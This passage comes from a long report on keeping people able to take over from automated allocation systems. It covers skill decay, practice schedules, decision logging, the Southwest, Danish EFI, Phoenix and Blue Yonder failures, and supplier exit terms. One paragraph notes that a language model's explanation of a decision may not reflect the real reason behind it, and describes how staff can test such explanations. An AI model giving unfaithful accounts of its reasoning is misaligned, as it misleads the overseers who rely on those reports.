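of the work. With Δ = 2, the tipping point is 33% when both have a skill of 0.5, but only 11% when both have a skill of 0.8. A better AI system therefore makes dependence more likely. It can also hide the problem for longer, because a worker who starts out less skilled than the AI may do better with its help for some time before falling behind where they would have been without it.

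These results depend on the model's assumptions. Huang and Vishnoi chose the form of the equations partly to make them solvable, and in the model anyone who works without AI eventually reaches perfect skill, which few people do. They show how someone could estimate Δ and κ from real records, but their example uses made-up data. They still found a split between a high-skill and a low-skill outcome when they changed many details, so the split does not depend on one formula. It does depend on the feedback loop, which they did not test on people. When workers could also learn from the AI's answers, those who delegated everything kept some skill instead of losing it all, but less than the AI had. Huang and Vishnoi say it would count against their account if early reliance on AI made no difference to the later skill of people who started out equally able.

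The result for fixed delegation may be the most useful one for an allocation system. In a control room, managers usually decide how much work the software does. If they keep that share fixed, the model has no tipping point. The tipping point returns if they let the share rise whenever the software beats the staff, which they would be tempted to do if they compared costs every month. A fixed minimum of manual work would prevent that.

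*The enrichment paradox* has a similar model, with added pressure to copy what other people do. The paper uses real data, but in each of four fields it sets the rate of forgetting to match a single observed decline, so the matches cannot test the model. For airline pilots, it treats a 38% failure rate on a test as if the average pilot had lost 38% of their ability. It also fits the model to school mathematics scores in 15 countries, using internet access as a stand-in for delegation, and notes that this cannot establish cause and effect. In the model's best-known result, human skill collapses suddenly once AI reaches about 85% of top human ability. The paper describes this threshold as hypothetical and not yet observed.

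The paper also simulates rules that require people to do some of their work without AI. On a scale from 0 to 1, skill settled at 0.16 with no rule, 0.22 when people did 10% of tasks themselves, 0.31 at 20% and 0.53 at 40%. The paper presents the 20% rule as preserving 92% more capability, but it still leaves people with less than a third of full skill. These figures are not a sound basis for a company's own target, but they suggest that practising without AI only occasionally may achieve little.

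A reasonable objection is that people who stop doing one task can get better at another. Heydari notes that delegation may make people better at supervising even as they lose practice at the work. *The enrichment paradox* tests a version of this idea with two skills and finds a modest overall gain if people put all the time they save into a skill that the AI lacks. The gain disappears once the AI is good at both.

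The objection is partly valid for allocation systems, because a company needs to preserve only the skills its fallback uses. If the fallback is to run the pumps on fixed rules, staff must know how to choose and adjust those rules, but they don't have to schedule pumps as well as the optimiser does.

### Choosing among the remedies

| Remedy | Main cost | What it helps to preserve | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
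| Scheduled manual shifts | Less efficient service and some extra risk | Manual skill and knowledge of the real system | Indirect, from studies of skill decay |
| Simulators | Building and updating them, and staff time | Responses to rare events | Some experiments on fault-finding, cited by Bainbridge |
| Sending some live tasks to people | Slower or costlier decisions | Judgement, and learning by new staff | A proposal and a related simulation |
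| Rotation through work still done by hand | Travel and replacement staff | General knowledge of the trade | None in the studies above |

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, and said that if this idea was laughable, the company must provide a simulator. Manual sessions are often cheaper than they sound. Suppose a water company has 12 operators who each schedule the pumps by hand for four hours a month, or 576 hours a year in total. If manual scheduling uses $60 more electricity an hour, the sessions cost about $35,000 a year, well within the $200,000 that the hypothetical company in the earlier example spends on upkeep.

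The company can keep the risk low by holding these sessions when its tanks are full and leaving the software ready to resume. The US aviation regulator similarly recommends that airline pilots fly by hand more often when their workload is low, according to *The enrichment paradox*. However, sessions held on quiet days do not prepare staff to manage the system during a storm.

Simulators can fill that gap. Bainbridge thought a very simple one could teach the basic behaviour of a process, and that only fast, accurate reactions required a realistic one. Still pictures are enough for faults that show up as a steady pattern on the control panel, but faults that develop over time need a moving simulation. A trainer can't simulate an unknown fault, but can use rare events the trainee has not heard of to teach a general way of working through them. For a pump planner, a cheap version would be to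 give trainees the demand and weather of a bad week from the company's records and have them write a schedule.

The exercise should use the screens and tools that staff would have in a real takeover. Arthur and colleagues found an average loss of 2.07 when the test conditions differed from the original training conditions, compared with 0.94 when they were the same. The larger figure is weak evidence because it comes from only four results and 98 people, but matching the conditions is usually easy. Bainbridge also warned that operators used to computer displays may struggle if those displays fail in an emergency, so staff should do some exercises without them.

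In the simulations in *The enrichment paradox*, skill rose from 0.13 to 0.35 when AI was unavailable a quarter of the time, because people had to do the work themselves. Announced manual sessions are a better way to provide that practice than making software fail without warning. Bainbridge considered artificially raising the failure rate to keep operators alert, but rejected the idea because they would stop trusting the system.

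*Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes that the software should sometimes give people tasks it would normally keep, to maintain their skills at a small loss of efficiency. Experts would write down the reasons for a decision or list the ways it could go wrong. For junior staff, the software would track what each person can do and choose tasks slightly beyond that, offering templates at first and withdrawing them as the person improves. The paper recommends this over having juniors watch the AI work, but it reports no test of the proposal.

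The closest thing to a test is Heydari's simulation of a workflow with several specialised stages, in which people had time to review only some of the AI's work. Assigning reviews according to how skills had developed produced better results than the best fixed schedule, and a simple priority rule kept nearly all of the gain. If that holds in practice, a company should give extra sessions to whoever is rustiest rather than the same number to everyone.

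How the software chooses which cases to pass to people also matters. If it passes on only the strange ones, people lose the everyday experience that helps them recognise what is strange. If it passes on only easy ones, they learn nothing that would help in a crisis. A random sample avoids both problems. A benefits agency could ask an assessor to set a budget for every tenth applicant before seeing the tool's answer, and compare the two before either takes effect, which would also reveal errors in the tool.

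In a rotation, staff work for a few weeks at a plant or desk that is still run by hand. This may suit new staff who have nowhere else to learn, but knowledge of one network is only partly useful in another. Rotation also stops being possible once every site uses the software.

The evidence and the practical demands of each method suggest a different starting point for each job. Pump planners can learn a lot from replaying recorded days, which puts no customer at risk. Dispatchers need short live sessions as well, because they cannot learn from a recording how to keep track of a grid as it changes. For assessors, the sample of blind decisions is probably best, since it uses real cases and adds little work to each interview.

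### Setting a practice interval

A company can work out how often its staff should practise by measuring how fast they forget. It first needs a test that resembles the takeover, such as scheduling a recorded day of pumping by hand, with marks for both accuracy and speed. It also needs a minimum score, below which the schedule would break a limit or take longer than the available time allows. Staff take the test right after a practice session and again after a break. The monthly rate of decay is

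β = ln(S₀ / S₁) / t,

where S₀ is the score right after practice, S₁ is the score after the break, t is the length of the break in months and ln is the natural logarithm. *The enrichment paradox* calculates its decay rates in the same way. The longest safe interval between sessions is then

ln(S₀ / M) / β,

where M is the minimum score.

Suppose operators average 90 points after practice and 78 three months later, and the minimum is 75. Then β = ln(90/78) / 3 = 0.048 a month, and the interval is ln(90/75) / 0.048 = 3.8 months. If skill instead fell in a straight line, by four points a month, it would reach the minimum after 3.75 months. The choice of curve makes little difference over so short a period, but it would matter a great deal in predicting scores two years ahead.

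The company should base the timetable on its weakest operator rather than the average, because that person may be on duty in an emergency. Suppose they score 85 after practice and 70 three months later. Their decay rate is 0.065 a month, so they reach the minimum after 1.9 months. The company should either have everyone practise about every seven weeks, or give that operator extra sessions and make sure they never work alone.

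The sessions also have to be long enough to restore the skill. If a hurried session brought the average operator back only to 84 points, the interval between sessions would shrink from 3.8 months to 2.4.

Taking a test is also practice, which makes forgetting look slower than it is. *Procedural skill retention and decay* identifies this problem in the research too. The company should count only the first attempt after a break, and can test some staff after two months and others after four instead of testing the same people twice. With only a dozen operators, a few unusual scores could shift the result a lot, so it makes sense to start with a short interval and lengthen it only after several rounds of good scores.

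A company with no measurements yet can start from the published rate, at which staff lose half of what training added in 6.5 months. Suppose an untrained person would score 40 on the same test and a trained person scores 90, so training adds 50 points. Staff would then lose about 3.8 points a month and fall from 90 to 75 in 3.9 months. The published rate comes from skills with a physical component, and skill at thinking tasks may fade faster, so practising every two or three months would be a safer start.

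Awareness of the system's present state fades within hours, so no such interval will preserve it. Each shift therefore needs a short briefing on what the software is doing, what it is set to do next and what has changed since the day before. The operator could then predict the tank levels or power flows an hour ahead and check the prediction afterward. This takes a few minutes, and the supervisor could treat a run of bad predictions as a warning that nobody on shift is ready to take over.

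## Keeping the records people need to resume

Even a well-practised operator can't run a water network without knowing how full the tanks are, and after a few years that information may exist only inside the allocation system. The system may also hold the only record of a repair slot promised to a contractor, or of why one district gets more pressure than its neighbours. Rebuilding such records is the D in the takeover cost, and searching for missing facts adds to the takeover time.

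### Four kinds of record

| Record | Example at a water company | When people need it |
|---|---|---|
| Present state | Tank levels, which pumps are running, where repair crews are | First hour |
| Commitments already made | A pump promised to contractors tomorrow morning | First hour if due that day, otherwise first week |
| Reasons and rules behind past allocations | Why one district gets extra pressure | First week for common exceptions, first year for complaints and new policy |
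| Working knowledge of the job | The order in which to start the pumps, and what to check after each | A short guide in the first hour, full instructions in the first week, training material in the first year |

Records of the present state go out of date fastest. If the last reading showed 2,500 cubic metres in a tank, the pumps have since stopped, and customers draw between 400 and 700 an hour, the tank could hold between 1,100 and 1,700 after two hours. If nobody knows whether the pumps stopped, the range is wider and someone has to drive out to check.

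Commitments are easy to overlook because no sensor measures them. If a dispatcher doesn't know that the software has already told a power station to start, they may start a second one to meet the same demand.

Staff who don't know the reasons behind past allocations can often manage for a few days by copying yesterday's plan, but they need those reasons once conditions change. For example, a district may get extra water pressure because it has a hospital on a hill or because nobody ever corrected an old setting, and the pump data look the same in both cases.

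Working knowledge is the hardest to write down. The regular manual sessions described earlier are a good time to record it, since the operator can note what they did, why, and what went wrong. Those notes describe the network as it is now, which may be very different from the one in a manual written before the software was introduced. The short guide should be on paper, in case the screens fail too.

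These deadlines suit a service that can fail within hours. A benefits agency has until the next payment date to find out whom it pays and how much, but it needs the reasons for each decision sooner than a water company does, because people can appeal.

### Southwest Airlines in December 2022

An airline's crew-scheduling software assigns pilots and flight attendants to flights, usually by optimisation rather than machine learning. It needs records of which city each person is in and how many more hours they can legally work. Every cancellation makes some of those records wrong, because the crew don't reach the city where their next flight starts.

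During winter storms in late December 2022, crew scheduling at Southwest Airlines could not keep up with the disruption. ch-aviation, an aviation news service, reports that the airline cancelled 16,900 flights over 11 days, an average of about 1,500 a day, and stranded more than two million passengers. If an airline had to locate the crew of each cancelled flight with a five-minute telephone call, the calls for an average day would take about 128 hours. Sixteen people could make them in an eight-hour shift, but some of the answers would be out of date before they finished.

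A year later the US Department of Transportation fined Southwest $140 million, which Rose (2023), in *Southwest will pay a $140 million fine for its meltdown*, describes as by far the department's largest penalty for consumer protection violations. The department's *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million for 2022 Holiday Meltdown* (2023) adds that Southwest paid more than $600 million back to passengers. The airline accepted the penalty without agreeing with the findings.

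Those findings mostly concern how Southwest treated its customers. According to Travel Weekly's *DOT fines Southwest a record $140 million for operational meltdown*, the department found that Southwest fell short in notifying more than a million passengers of delays and cancellations, because the scale of the disruption overwhelmed its staff and automated messages. The department also found that thousands of people did not get proper and prompt refunds. Southwest set up a web page for refund requests during the crisis, but requests with small mistakes in the flight or personal details got lost.

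The refund page is the clearest failure of record-keeping in the case. The findings do not show how many cancellations better crew records would have prevented. The storms would have grounded some flights anyway, and passengers would have been due refunds for those too. The department had also been investigating whether Southwest scheduled more holiday flights than it could run, but it closed that investigation as part of the settlement, so the question remains open.

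Even so, both problems have simple remedies. Crews can report their location and hours through a basic form that works when the scheduling software fails. Any form an organisation sets up in an emergency should send entries that don't match the organisation's records to a person, who can spot a mistyped flight number.

### Denmark's debt collection system

In Denmark, many of the records were wrong before anyone stopped the software. EFI (*Et Fælles Inddrivelsessystem*, or "one shared collection system") collected unpaid taxes, fines and other debts to public bodies. It used fixed rules to decide whom to take money from and how, whereas most allocation systems decide who gets something. The tax authority, SKAT, introduced it in stages from 2013. The government stopped it in 2015 because of serious errors, including unlawful collection, according to *Udvikling af det nye inddrivelsessystem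 og tilslutning af fordringshavere* (2019), a report on the replacement system by Rigsrevisionen, Denmark's state auditor.

Some of the errors were in the software. EFI could keep taking money from people's wages after they had paid off a debt, and it sent no notice if it could not find a valid address. The consultancy Accenture (2015) spent about eight months analysing EFI and its debt register, DMI. The Danish news service DKNyt reported that a draft of the analysis described fundamental faults that nobody would ever be able to fix. It also reported that EFI collected debts that were too old to collect lawfully.

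Other errors were already in the records when the debts arrived, so better software would still have collected those debts wrongly. About 800 public bodies can send debts for collection, and the tax ministry's analyses in 2016 and 2017 found that some of their claims were faulty or incomplete. Gældsstyrelsen, the agency that now collects the debts, explains that a data error can make an expired debt look new or leave a bankrupt company listed as a debtor.

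Caseworkers therefore had to check debts by hand. In December 2019 the agency reported that it could now lawfully collect 325,000 of them, worth DKK 4.1 billion. If each check took 15 minutes, which is only a guess, D for this agency would be about 81,000 hours, or a year's work for 50 people.

Stopping the software also put valid debts at risk. A debt expires unless the creditor acts in time, and on 8 September 2015 SKAT paused the steps that prevent this. From 19 November, a new law postponed the deadlines, but some debts had very probably expired in the ten weeks between. With a list of the debts closest to expiry, drawn up before the stop, staff would have known which ones to save first.

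SKAT had also been cutting staff. The government expected EFI to free up employees, and the tax workers' union, Dansk Told & Skatteforbund, wrote that SKAT gave notice of about 375 dismissals in June 2013, or about 5% of its workforce. These cuts covered all of SKAT, so the total does not show how many experienced debt collectors left. Rigsrevisionen's *SKATs forvaltning af restancer*, an audit from when EFI was new, warned that SKAT's decisions about resources for collection would probably make the backlog worse. After the stop, DKNyt reported the union chairman's estimate that collection would take 1,000 extra staff. A union has reason to choose a high number, but even half of that would have exceeded the 375 dismissals.

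Recovery took far longer than the ministry had planned. The ministry kept DMI to store debts and do limited collection, and bought PSRM to replace EFI, on a budget of DKK 1.1 billion. It expected to connect all the creditors by mid-2019, but by that August it had connected only 47, some of them partly. Rigsrevisionen's *Revisionen af statens forvaltning i 2022* (2023) gives the totals below, adjusted to 2022 prices.

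| Year | Owed at year end (DKK billion) | Collected during the year (DKK billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 101.7 | 7.5 |
| 2015 | 116.2 | 7.7 |
| 2016 | 135.3 | 6.9 |
| 2018 | 150.3 | 9.0 |
| 2020 | 166.2 | 12.6 |
| 2022 | 154.9 | 12.6 |

Collections fell by only about 10% in 2016 and then rose. In 2018 the money came from voluntary payments and deductions from sums the state owed to debtors. Gældsstyrelsen noted that monthly receipts were well above their level before the stop. Someone who watched only the receipts might have thought the takeover was complete, even though the amount owed had grown by nearly half since 2014.

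At the end of 2022, DKK 106.6 billion of the debt was still in DMI. About 38% of it, or DKK 40.7 billion, might have had faulty data or doubtful legal force. For more than half of these doubtful debts, the ministry had not decided how to solve the problem.

Bad records explain only part of the losses. DMI could not deduct debts from wages, one of the most effective ways to collect. Rigsrevisionen calculated that wage deductions and instalment plans could have brought in up to DKK 4 billion more from DMI's debtors in 2022. Only about DKK 0.9 billion of that involved debts with doubtful records, so most of this loss came from missing collection tools. Rigsrevisionen had also criticised Danish debt collection since 2008, five years before EFI.

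The new software eventually stopped being the main obstacle. Rigsrevisionen later accepted the ministry's projections that PSRM could handle the expected number of debts. But Gældsstyrelsen's *En halv mia. kr. betalt i gæld til det offentlige* (2025) shows that DMI still held citizens' debts ten years after the stop, and the agency concedes in its *Mål- og resultatplan* for 2025 that it has not yet reached its goal.

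A benefits agency, or anyone else whose decisions have legal force, should check its records while the software still works. Each year, staff could take a random sample of 200 cases and try to establish the legal basis, dates and amount of each without using the system's own conclusions. If they couldn't do this for, for example, 38% of the sample, the agency would find out before it had to take over from the software.

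### What to record for each decision

Electricity and water companies may be badly prepared as well. An expert told Wilden in October 2026 that most utilities could not reconstruct an AI system's decisions, but this was a personal judgement and no survey backs it up. A company can test its own records in an afternoon by picking a few decisions from last month and asking someone who was not on duty to work out what information the software had, what it did and what people changed.

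To pass that test, the company needs at least these items for every decision:

- the inputs, as the software received them, with the time and source of each
- the version of the model or rules, and its settings
- the output, and the best alternative that the software rejected
- the operating limits in force
- any change a person made, with the reason.

The record should include more than the model's version number. *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack* (Dvorackova, 2026) points out that an AI system's behaviour also depends on its data, configurations and policies. If the system includes a language model, the record should therefore include the instructions the model received. For a tool that applies fixed rules, such as Australia's aged care assessment, it should include those rules.

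Here is an invented entry for the water company. Each pump delivers 500 cubic metres an hour.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Pump schedule, 14 March, 02:00 |
| Inputs | Tank at 3,100 m³ (level sensor, 01:58); expected demand 300 m³ an hour; electricity 10 cents per kWh until 05:00, then 20 cents; pump 3 under repair |
| Version | Optimiser 5.2, settings of 2 March |
| Output | Run pumps 1 and 2 from 02:00 to 05:00 |
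| Rejected alternative | Pump 1 alone from 02:00 to 08:00, $60 dearer |
| Limits in force | Tank between 2,500 and 6,000 m³ |
| Human change | 02:06, duty operator: stop pump 2 at 04:00, noisy bearing |
| Expected result | Tank at 4,700 m³ at 05:00 |

If the software failed at 03:00, whoever took over could see from this entry that both pumps should be running, that somebody has to stop pump 2 in an hour, and that the tank should hold about 3,800 cubic metres. If the tank held much less, they would know that something else was wrong. They could also see that the alternative schedule costs only $60 more, which would be useful if the noisy bearing got worse.

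Staff must be able to read all this when the supplier's software is unavailable. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, a November 2026 analysis of EU law, Piernot observes that the organisation that must explain a decision often does not hold the evidence. The system should therefore regularly export its records as plain text or a spreadsheet, with units written out and codes explained, to a computer where the allocation system can't alter them. The water company could reasonably export the present state and commitments every few minutes and everything else every night. Its contract must give it the right to this data.

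The best test of an export is to have an operator open it on an ordinary laptop and write the next schedule from it. This quickly reveals missing units and unexplained codes.

### Why outputs and explanations are not enough

Operators need a record of the readings that led to each output, as well as the output itself. Many systems already log their outputs, and managers may assume that is enough. But if the log at a water treatment plant contains only "dose 12 milligrams per litre", an operator can't use it to work out the dose when the river is muddier.

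An output log also omits the options the software rejected. In a network security example from Utility Dive, an AI filter reduces 10,000 events a day to 500 alerts and leaves no explanation of the other 9,500. An allocation system creates the same gap when it passes over a battery or turns down an applicant. A log of instructions to power stations would not list a cheap battery that received none, so an engineer could not use the log to answer the owner's complaint. An optimiser can record each eligible unit or person that got nothing. Recording every possibility it rejected would be excessive, since there may be millions.

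Running the software again with the same inputs does not reliably replace missing records. Dvorackova notes that some AI models are nondeterministic, so the same input can produce different outputs. The software may also be unavailable after a supplier's bankruptcy or a cyberattack.

An AI-written explanation may not give the real reason for a decision. A language model can produce a sensible paragraph about why the pumps started at 02:00 even if the actual calculation depended on something else. Staff can check the explanation only if the inputs are on record. Suppose it gives the electricity price as the reason. Staff can run the optimiser again with a flat price, and if it produces the same schedule, the price was not the reason. Explanations can still help staff find their way through a long record, as long as the organisation stores them alongside the facts and labels them as AI-written.

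People taking over from a neural network can often derive a workable rule from the recorded inputs and results. They don't need to know why the network chose a particular dose, which even a perfect record won't reveal. A waterworks could group two years of entries by how cloudy and how warm the river was, discard those where the treated water turned out badly, and take the middle dose from each group. The result would be a reference table like the one K-water's operators used before automation. It would cover only conditions that had already occurred and would repeat any mistake nobody had noticed, so staff should compare it with laboratory tests before relying on it.

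### Storage, staff time and privacy

Storage costs little for most of these systems. A treatment plant that makes a decision every minute for each of eight processes produces about 4.2 million entries a year. At 10 kilobytes each, they take up 42 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Camera images and copies of large AI models need far more space, and a supplier may refuse to hand over the models.

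If operators change 20 of the software's decisions a day and spend a minute recording the reason for each, this takes about 120 hours a year and costs $6,000 at $50 an hour. They will skip it when they are busy, which is when the reasons are most informative. Choosing from a short list of common reasons, with space for a note, takes seconds, and operators can add detail when they have time. The company should not use these records to count how often each person disagrees with the software, or operators will stop changing its decisions or stop giving their real reasons.

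Privacy matters much more for a benefits tool than for a pump, because the tool's inputs may include whether someone can wash without help or is losing their memory. A full record of such decisions is a tempting target for thieves, and staff could misuse it. The agency can store names separately from the answers, linked by a code, and log everyone who looks a person up. It can also leave out anything the tool did not use. But the caseworkers who resume the work need both names and answers, so the agency has to decide in advance who may link the names to the answers in an emergency.

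The hardest question is when to delete records. Deleting early protects people from leaks, but it can leave an agency having to act on decisions whose basis it can no longer establish, as happened in Denmark. A sensible rule is to keep the full entry for as long as the decision has effect or the person can challenge it, then remove the name and keep only what helps staff reconstruct the rules. The full entry for a debt may have to be kept for decades, while a few years is enough for a pump schedule if those years include some bad storms. Pump records still need protection, because they would show an attacker when the tanks are lowest.

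## Retiring old systems and contracting with suppliers

Trained staff and good records are not enough if the old method no longer exists. Organisations usually retire it on a date fixed years earlier, to avoid paying for two systems. After that, their ability to take back control depends largely on what their contract with the supplier allows.

### Canada's Phoenix pay system

Phoenix, the system that calculates the pay of Canada's federal employees, is an unusually well-documented example of an employer giving up its old method before the new one worked. Phoenix is not AI, and it does not allocate a limited resource, because employment terms already determine what the government owes each person.

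*Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018), by the Office of the Auditor General of Canada, describes the project up to its launch. In 2009 the government set out to replace a 40-year-old system that paid 290,000 people. It expected to save C$70 million a year, largely by eliminating about 1,200 positions for pay advisers, the specialists who process pay and correct errors. A new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick, would do their work with 460 advisers. Many of the experienced advisers did not move there.

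Before the move to Miramichi, a pay adviser handled 184 employees' files on average. The plan assumed 200 after the move and at least 400 once Phoenix was running. By July 2015 the department in charge knew the real figure was about 150. At that rate, the 184,000 employees whose pay the centre was taking over needed about 1,230 advisers, roughly the number of positions the government had eliminated.

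The project's executives also cut the software and its testing. IBM had estimated the cost at C$274 million against a budget of C$155 million, so the executives removed or postponed more than 100 functions, including the processing of retroactive pay. In June 2015 they cancelled a pilot in one department because of major defects, and decided not to delay the launch to run another. The auditors checked 111 planned functions and found that 30 were missing at launch. A fifth of the others had failed a test that nobody repeated, and nobody tested the system as a whole.

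Less than two weeks before Phoenix launched, the consultancy Gartner recommended starting with a few departments and keeping the old system running in parallel. The executives did not consider the advice before going ahead. In January 2016, officials had already told other departments that a delay was risky, partly because they lacked the money to keep the old system going and job cuts had removed the pay advisers it needed. The contingency plan also offered no real way back to the old system, since in all but one of its scenarios Phoenix would keep running while staff fixed the problem.

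Phoenix went live in February and April 2016. A year later, about half of employees had an error in their pay on a single payday, and by June 2017 the outstanding overpayments and underpayments totaled more than C$520 million.

The government is replacing Phoenix with Dayforce, at an estimated cost of more than C$4.2 billion, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Opportunity to address risks before launching the government’s new pay system*. The estimate leaves out important costs of moving departments to Dayforce but includes human resources software, so it doesn't measure the cost of Phoenix's failure alone. In September 2025 the pay centre still had a backlog of 233,653 transactions, two-thirds of them more than a year old. The Government of Canada's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026) emphasises that the number of waiting transactions has fallen by 65%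 since January 2018, and puts it at about 220,000 in March 2026.

In January 2026 the department shortened the move to Dayforce by about three years, partly to avoid the cost and complexity of running two systems at once. The auditors warn that old errors could carry over into Dayforce if staff do not clear the backlog first.

Phoenix would probably have gone badly even with the old system in reserve, because so many functions were missing or faulty, so we can't tell from this case how much of the cost came from being unable to switch back. Its errors were also easier to notice than errors in an allocation system would be. Employees know roughly what they should earn, but a disabled applicant whose budget is too small may have no correct figure to compare it with. An agency that buys a budget tool therefore has a greater need to run the old and new systems in parallel than a payroll office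 does.

### When to end parallel running

Phoenix's failures suggest four conditions that an organisation should meet before it switches off the old method.

Before an organization retires an old system, it should have run the old and new methods side by side through a full business cycle. A comparison covering only one or two paydays, for example, might not include any retroactive pay. A water company needs about a year, to cover summer demand and winter pipe bursts, and a benefits agency needs at least one round of reassessments.

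The comparison should also include an exceptional period, such as a severe storm or a surge in applications. If none occurs, staff can run the comparison on records from a past one, or retire the old method for ordinary days only and keep it for exceptional periods until the comparison has covered one.

Someone then has to explain the differences between the two sets of results. This is simple for pay, where both systems produce an amount and one of them is wrong. A water network can follow only one pump schedule at a time, so staff must calculate what the other schedule would have cost and how full it would have left the tanks, or use the two methods on alternate days, as Luo and colleagues did with cooling. Some differences will come from errors in the old method. If there are too many differences to examine, staff can check every large one and a random sample of the small ones. But if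 they check 100 small differences and find no fault, as many as 3% of the small differences could still be faults.

Finally, a named person should sign the decision, with the evidence and any unexplained differences attached. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada found no record of the decision to launch Phoenix. The department's top official relied entirely on the executives running the project, who did not mention the serious problems they knew about. An outside review did not make up for this, because the same executives had authority over the reviewers and approved the interview list, which included only project staff. The signer should be someone who would have to run the service if the software failed, and whose career does not depend on the project finishing on time.

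Parallel running needs enough staff for both methods, so job cuts have to come after the signature. The extra cost can be worthwhile even if a serious fault is unlikely. Suppose the invented water company from earlier could keep its old method for three more months, until the storm season ends, at $50,000 a month. If having that method ready would save $3.2 million in a takeover, the extra $150,000 is worth spending if there is at least a 5% chance that those months reveal a fault serious enough to force one.

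The company can also retire the old method in stages. It can first end daily use of the method, keep the software installed for another year, and then cancel the licence and delete the software.

### The attack on Blue Yonder

Blue Yonder sells software that forecasts demand, runs warehouses and schedules staff. On 21 November 2024, a ransomware attack hit the computers on which it ran this software for some customers. In the first few days, Blue Yonder's *Customer Update* (2024) gave no date for restoring service. By 12 December, it reported that a "significant majority" of affected customers had their service back. A customer with no backup plan could have waited three weeks without knowing when service would return.

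Five days after the British supermarket chain Morrisons lost the software that managed its warehouses for fresh food, a spokesperson said the company was operating on its "back up systems", according to Logistics Matters' *Blue Yonder responds to ransomware attack* (2024). But Morrisons' logistics director, Ross Eggleton, soon described the situation differently in Logistics Matters' *Morrisons group director for logistics on the firm’s ransomware comeback* (2024): "No contingency, system wise paralysed." Warehouse operations had stopped at seven sites, with a million cases on the floor and another half a million waiting on suppliers' vehicles.

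Staff wrote picking sheets by hand on the first day and counted the warehouse stock on the third. On the fourth, the first site began using a new warehouse system on Morrisons' own servers, and the others followed within ten days. So Morrisons had a backup by the time it told reporters about one, but by Eggleton's account it had built it after the attack.

The recovery was fast, but the effects lasted much longer than ten days. LBC (2025) reported that the chief executive said in late January that the company had been unable to see its stock levels for four days and that availability in its shops had still not fully recovered. According to Morrisons (2025), sales growth at comparable shops was 4.9% in the quarter before the attack, 2.1% in the quarter that included it and 3.9% in the next. If growth would otherwise have been about halfway between the rates in the quarters before and after,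 Morrisons lost roughly £90 million in sales. Other things may also have slowed sales, and lost profit would be much less than lost sales.

Other customers reported less trouble. Sainsbury's, a rival supermarket, said it had a backup and was not experiencing disruption, according to Heinzl (2024), in *Starbucks is using pens and paper to track pay after vendor hack*. It had its service back within five days. The Dutch chain Hema told Reul (2024), in *Ransomware attack hits retailers worldwide*, that it had some logistics delays but no empty shelves and no need for extra staff. But Reul also reports that the attack disrupted fresh supplies at both Sainsbury's and Morrisons.

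Starbucks lost the program that schedules shifts and records hours in its North American cafés. Managers used pen and paper instead, and for one week the company paid people for their scheduled shifts, whether or not they had worked them. It had plenty of time because it usually writes schedules three weeks ahead. The fallback was crude, but it could start at once, and Starbucks could correct the pay later.

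In these accounts, companies that had prepared a fallback did better, but the evidence is weak. The accounts come mostly from spokespeople with a reason to reassure shoppers, and the companies had lost different software products. Some customers may also have been lucky. Asda and Waitrose use Blue Yonder's software too, and told The Grocer that they were unaffected. The attack hit Blue Yonder's private cloud, and the company said it saw no suspicious activity in the public cloud it also uses, so whether a customer was affected may have depended on where its software ran.

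### Contract terms for leaving

To do what Morrisons did, a customer needs a working copy of suitable software, its own settings and the right to use both. It should get these written into the contract before signing.

| Term | Purpose | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Data export | Staff or a new supplier can start from current data | The supplier may provide files that no other software can read |
| Documentation | Other engineers can learn how the system works | It goes out of date with each update |
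| Access to models and settings | The customer can keep the system running or copy its rules | Suppliers guard trained models, which may also need special computers |
| Transition help | The supplier's engineers assist with the move | A bankrupt supplier, or one under attack, has nobody to send |
| Step-in rights | The customer can run the service itself if the supplier fails | It needs staff who know how, and may not get access to computers that other customers share |
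| Notice of model changes | Staff can test an update before it takes effect | Urgent security fixes cannot wait, and the supplier may describe a big change as minor |
| Break dates | The customer can leave at set times without a penalty | The date may pass before a replacement is ready |

Transition help and step-in rights are most useful in a dispute with a supplier that still functions. The customer should also prepare for the supplier's sudden failure. It can have the supplier deposit the software, settings and instructions with an independent company, which releases them if the supplier collapses. Somebody should try to rebuild the system from the deposit once a year, because one missing password may make the deposit useless.

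A notice of change helps only if the customer acts on it. A water company could keep records of 50 days, including several with storms, and have each new version produce schedules for those days before it goes live. If the new schedules differ much from the old ones, staff should find out why before accepting the update. The contract should let them stay on the previous version while they investigate.

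If choosing a new supplier takes nine months and parallel running takes a year, the company has to start 21 months before the break date it wants to use. If the contract requires six months' notice, the company would have to commit to leaving when the parallel run is only half finished. It should negotiate a shorter notice period or the right to extend the old contract month by month. Otherwise it may renew for several years because it started too late, and the contract-exit term in the takeover cost will rise again.

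### Switching rules and exit plans

Cloud customers in the EU have some of these rights by law. The European Union's *Data Act* (2023) sets out rules for switching providers, which have applied since 12 September 2025:

1. The customer can start a switch by giving notice, and the contract cannot require more than two months of it.
2. The provider then has 30 days to complete the move. During that time it must keep the service running and give reasonable help, as Hannes Snellman's *Switching between data processing services* sets out.
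3. If 30 days is not technically feasible, the provider can take up to seven months, Linklaters' *EU* explains.
4. After the transition, the customer has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data.

From 12 January 2027, providers may not charge for the switch itself. Nordqvist (2026) points out in *EU cloud switching fees end in January* that they can still charge for moving data between two services that a customer uses at the same time, and that the customer still pays for its own migration work. Both costs matter when the old and new systems run in parallel. A thirty-day transition is too short to cover a full business cycle. The Act lets the customer extend it once, but the customer will be paying for two services in the meantime.

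The rules have other gaps for a buyer of an allocation system. The provider can withhold data about the internal workings of its service to protect trade secrets, as long as this does not impede the switch. It could well argue that this exception covers a trained model, so a customer might leave with every tank reading but no way to reproduce the dosing decisions. DLA Piper (2025) expects the rules to cover most cloud software, but the rules make an exception for services whose main features the provider built specially for one customer. A program heavily adapted to one city's pipes might fall under that exception.

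The Data Act also leaves it unclear whether a customer can end a fixed-term contract early or can only demand that the provider move the customer's data, according to Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*. Proposed amendments would expressly allow proportionate penalties for leaving early. They would also exempt many adapted services and smaller providers from most of the switching rules for contracts signed by 12 September 2025. EU governments agreed their negotiating position in October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but the amendments are not yet law. A buyer should therefore write the exit terms it needs into the contract and treat the Act as a minimum.

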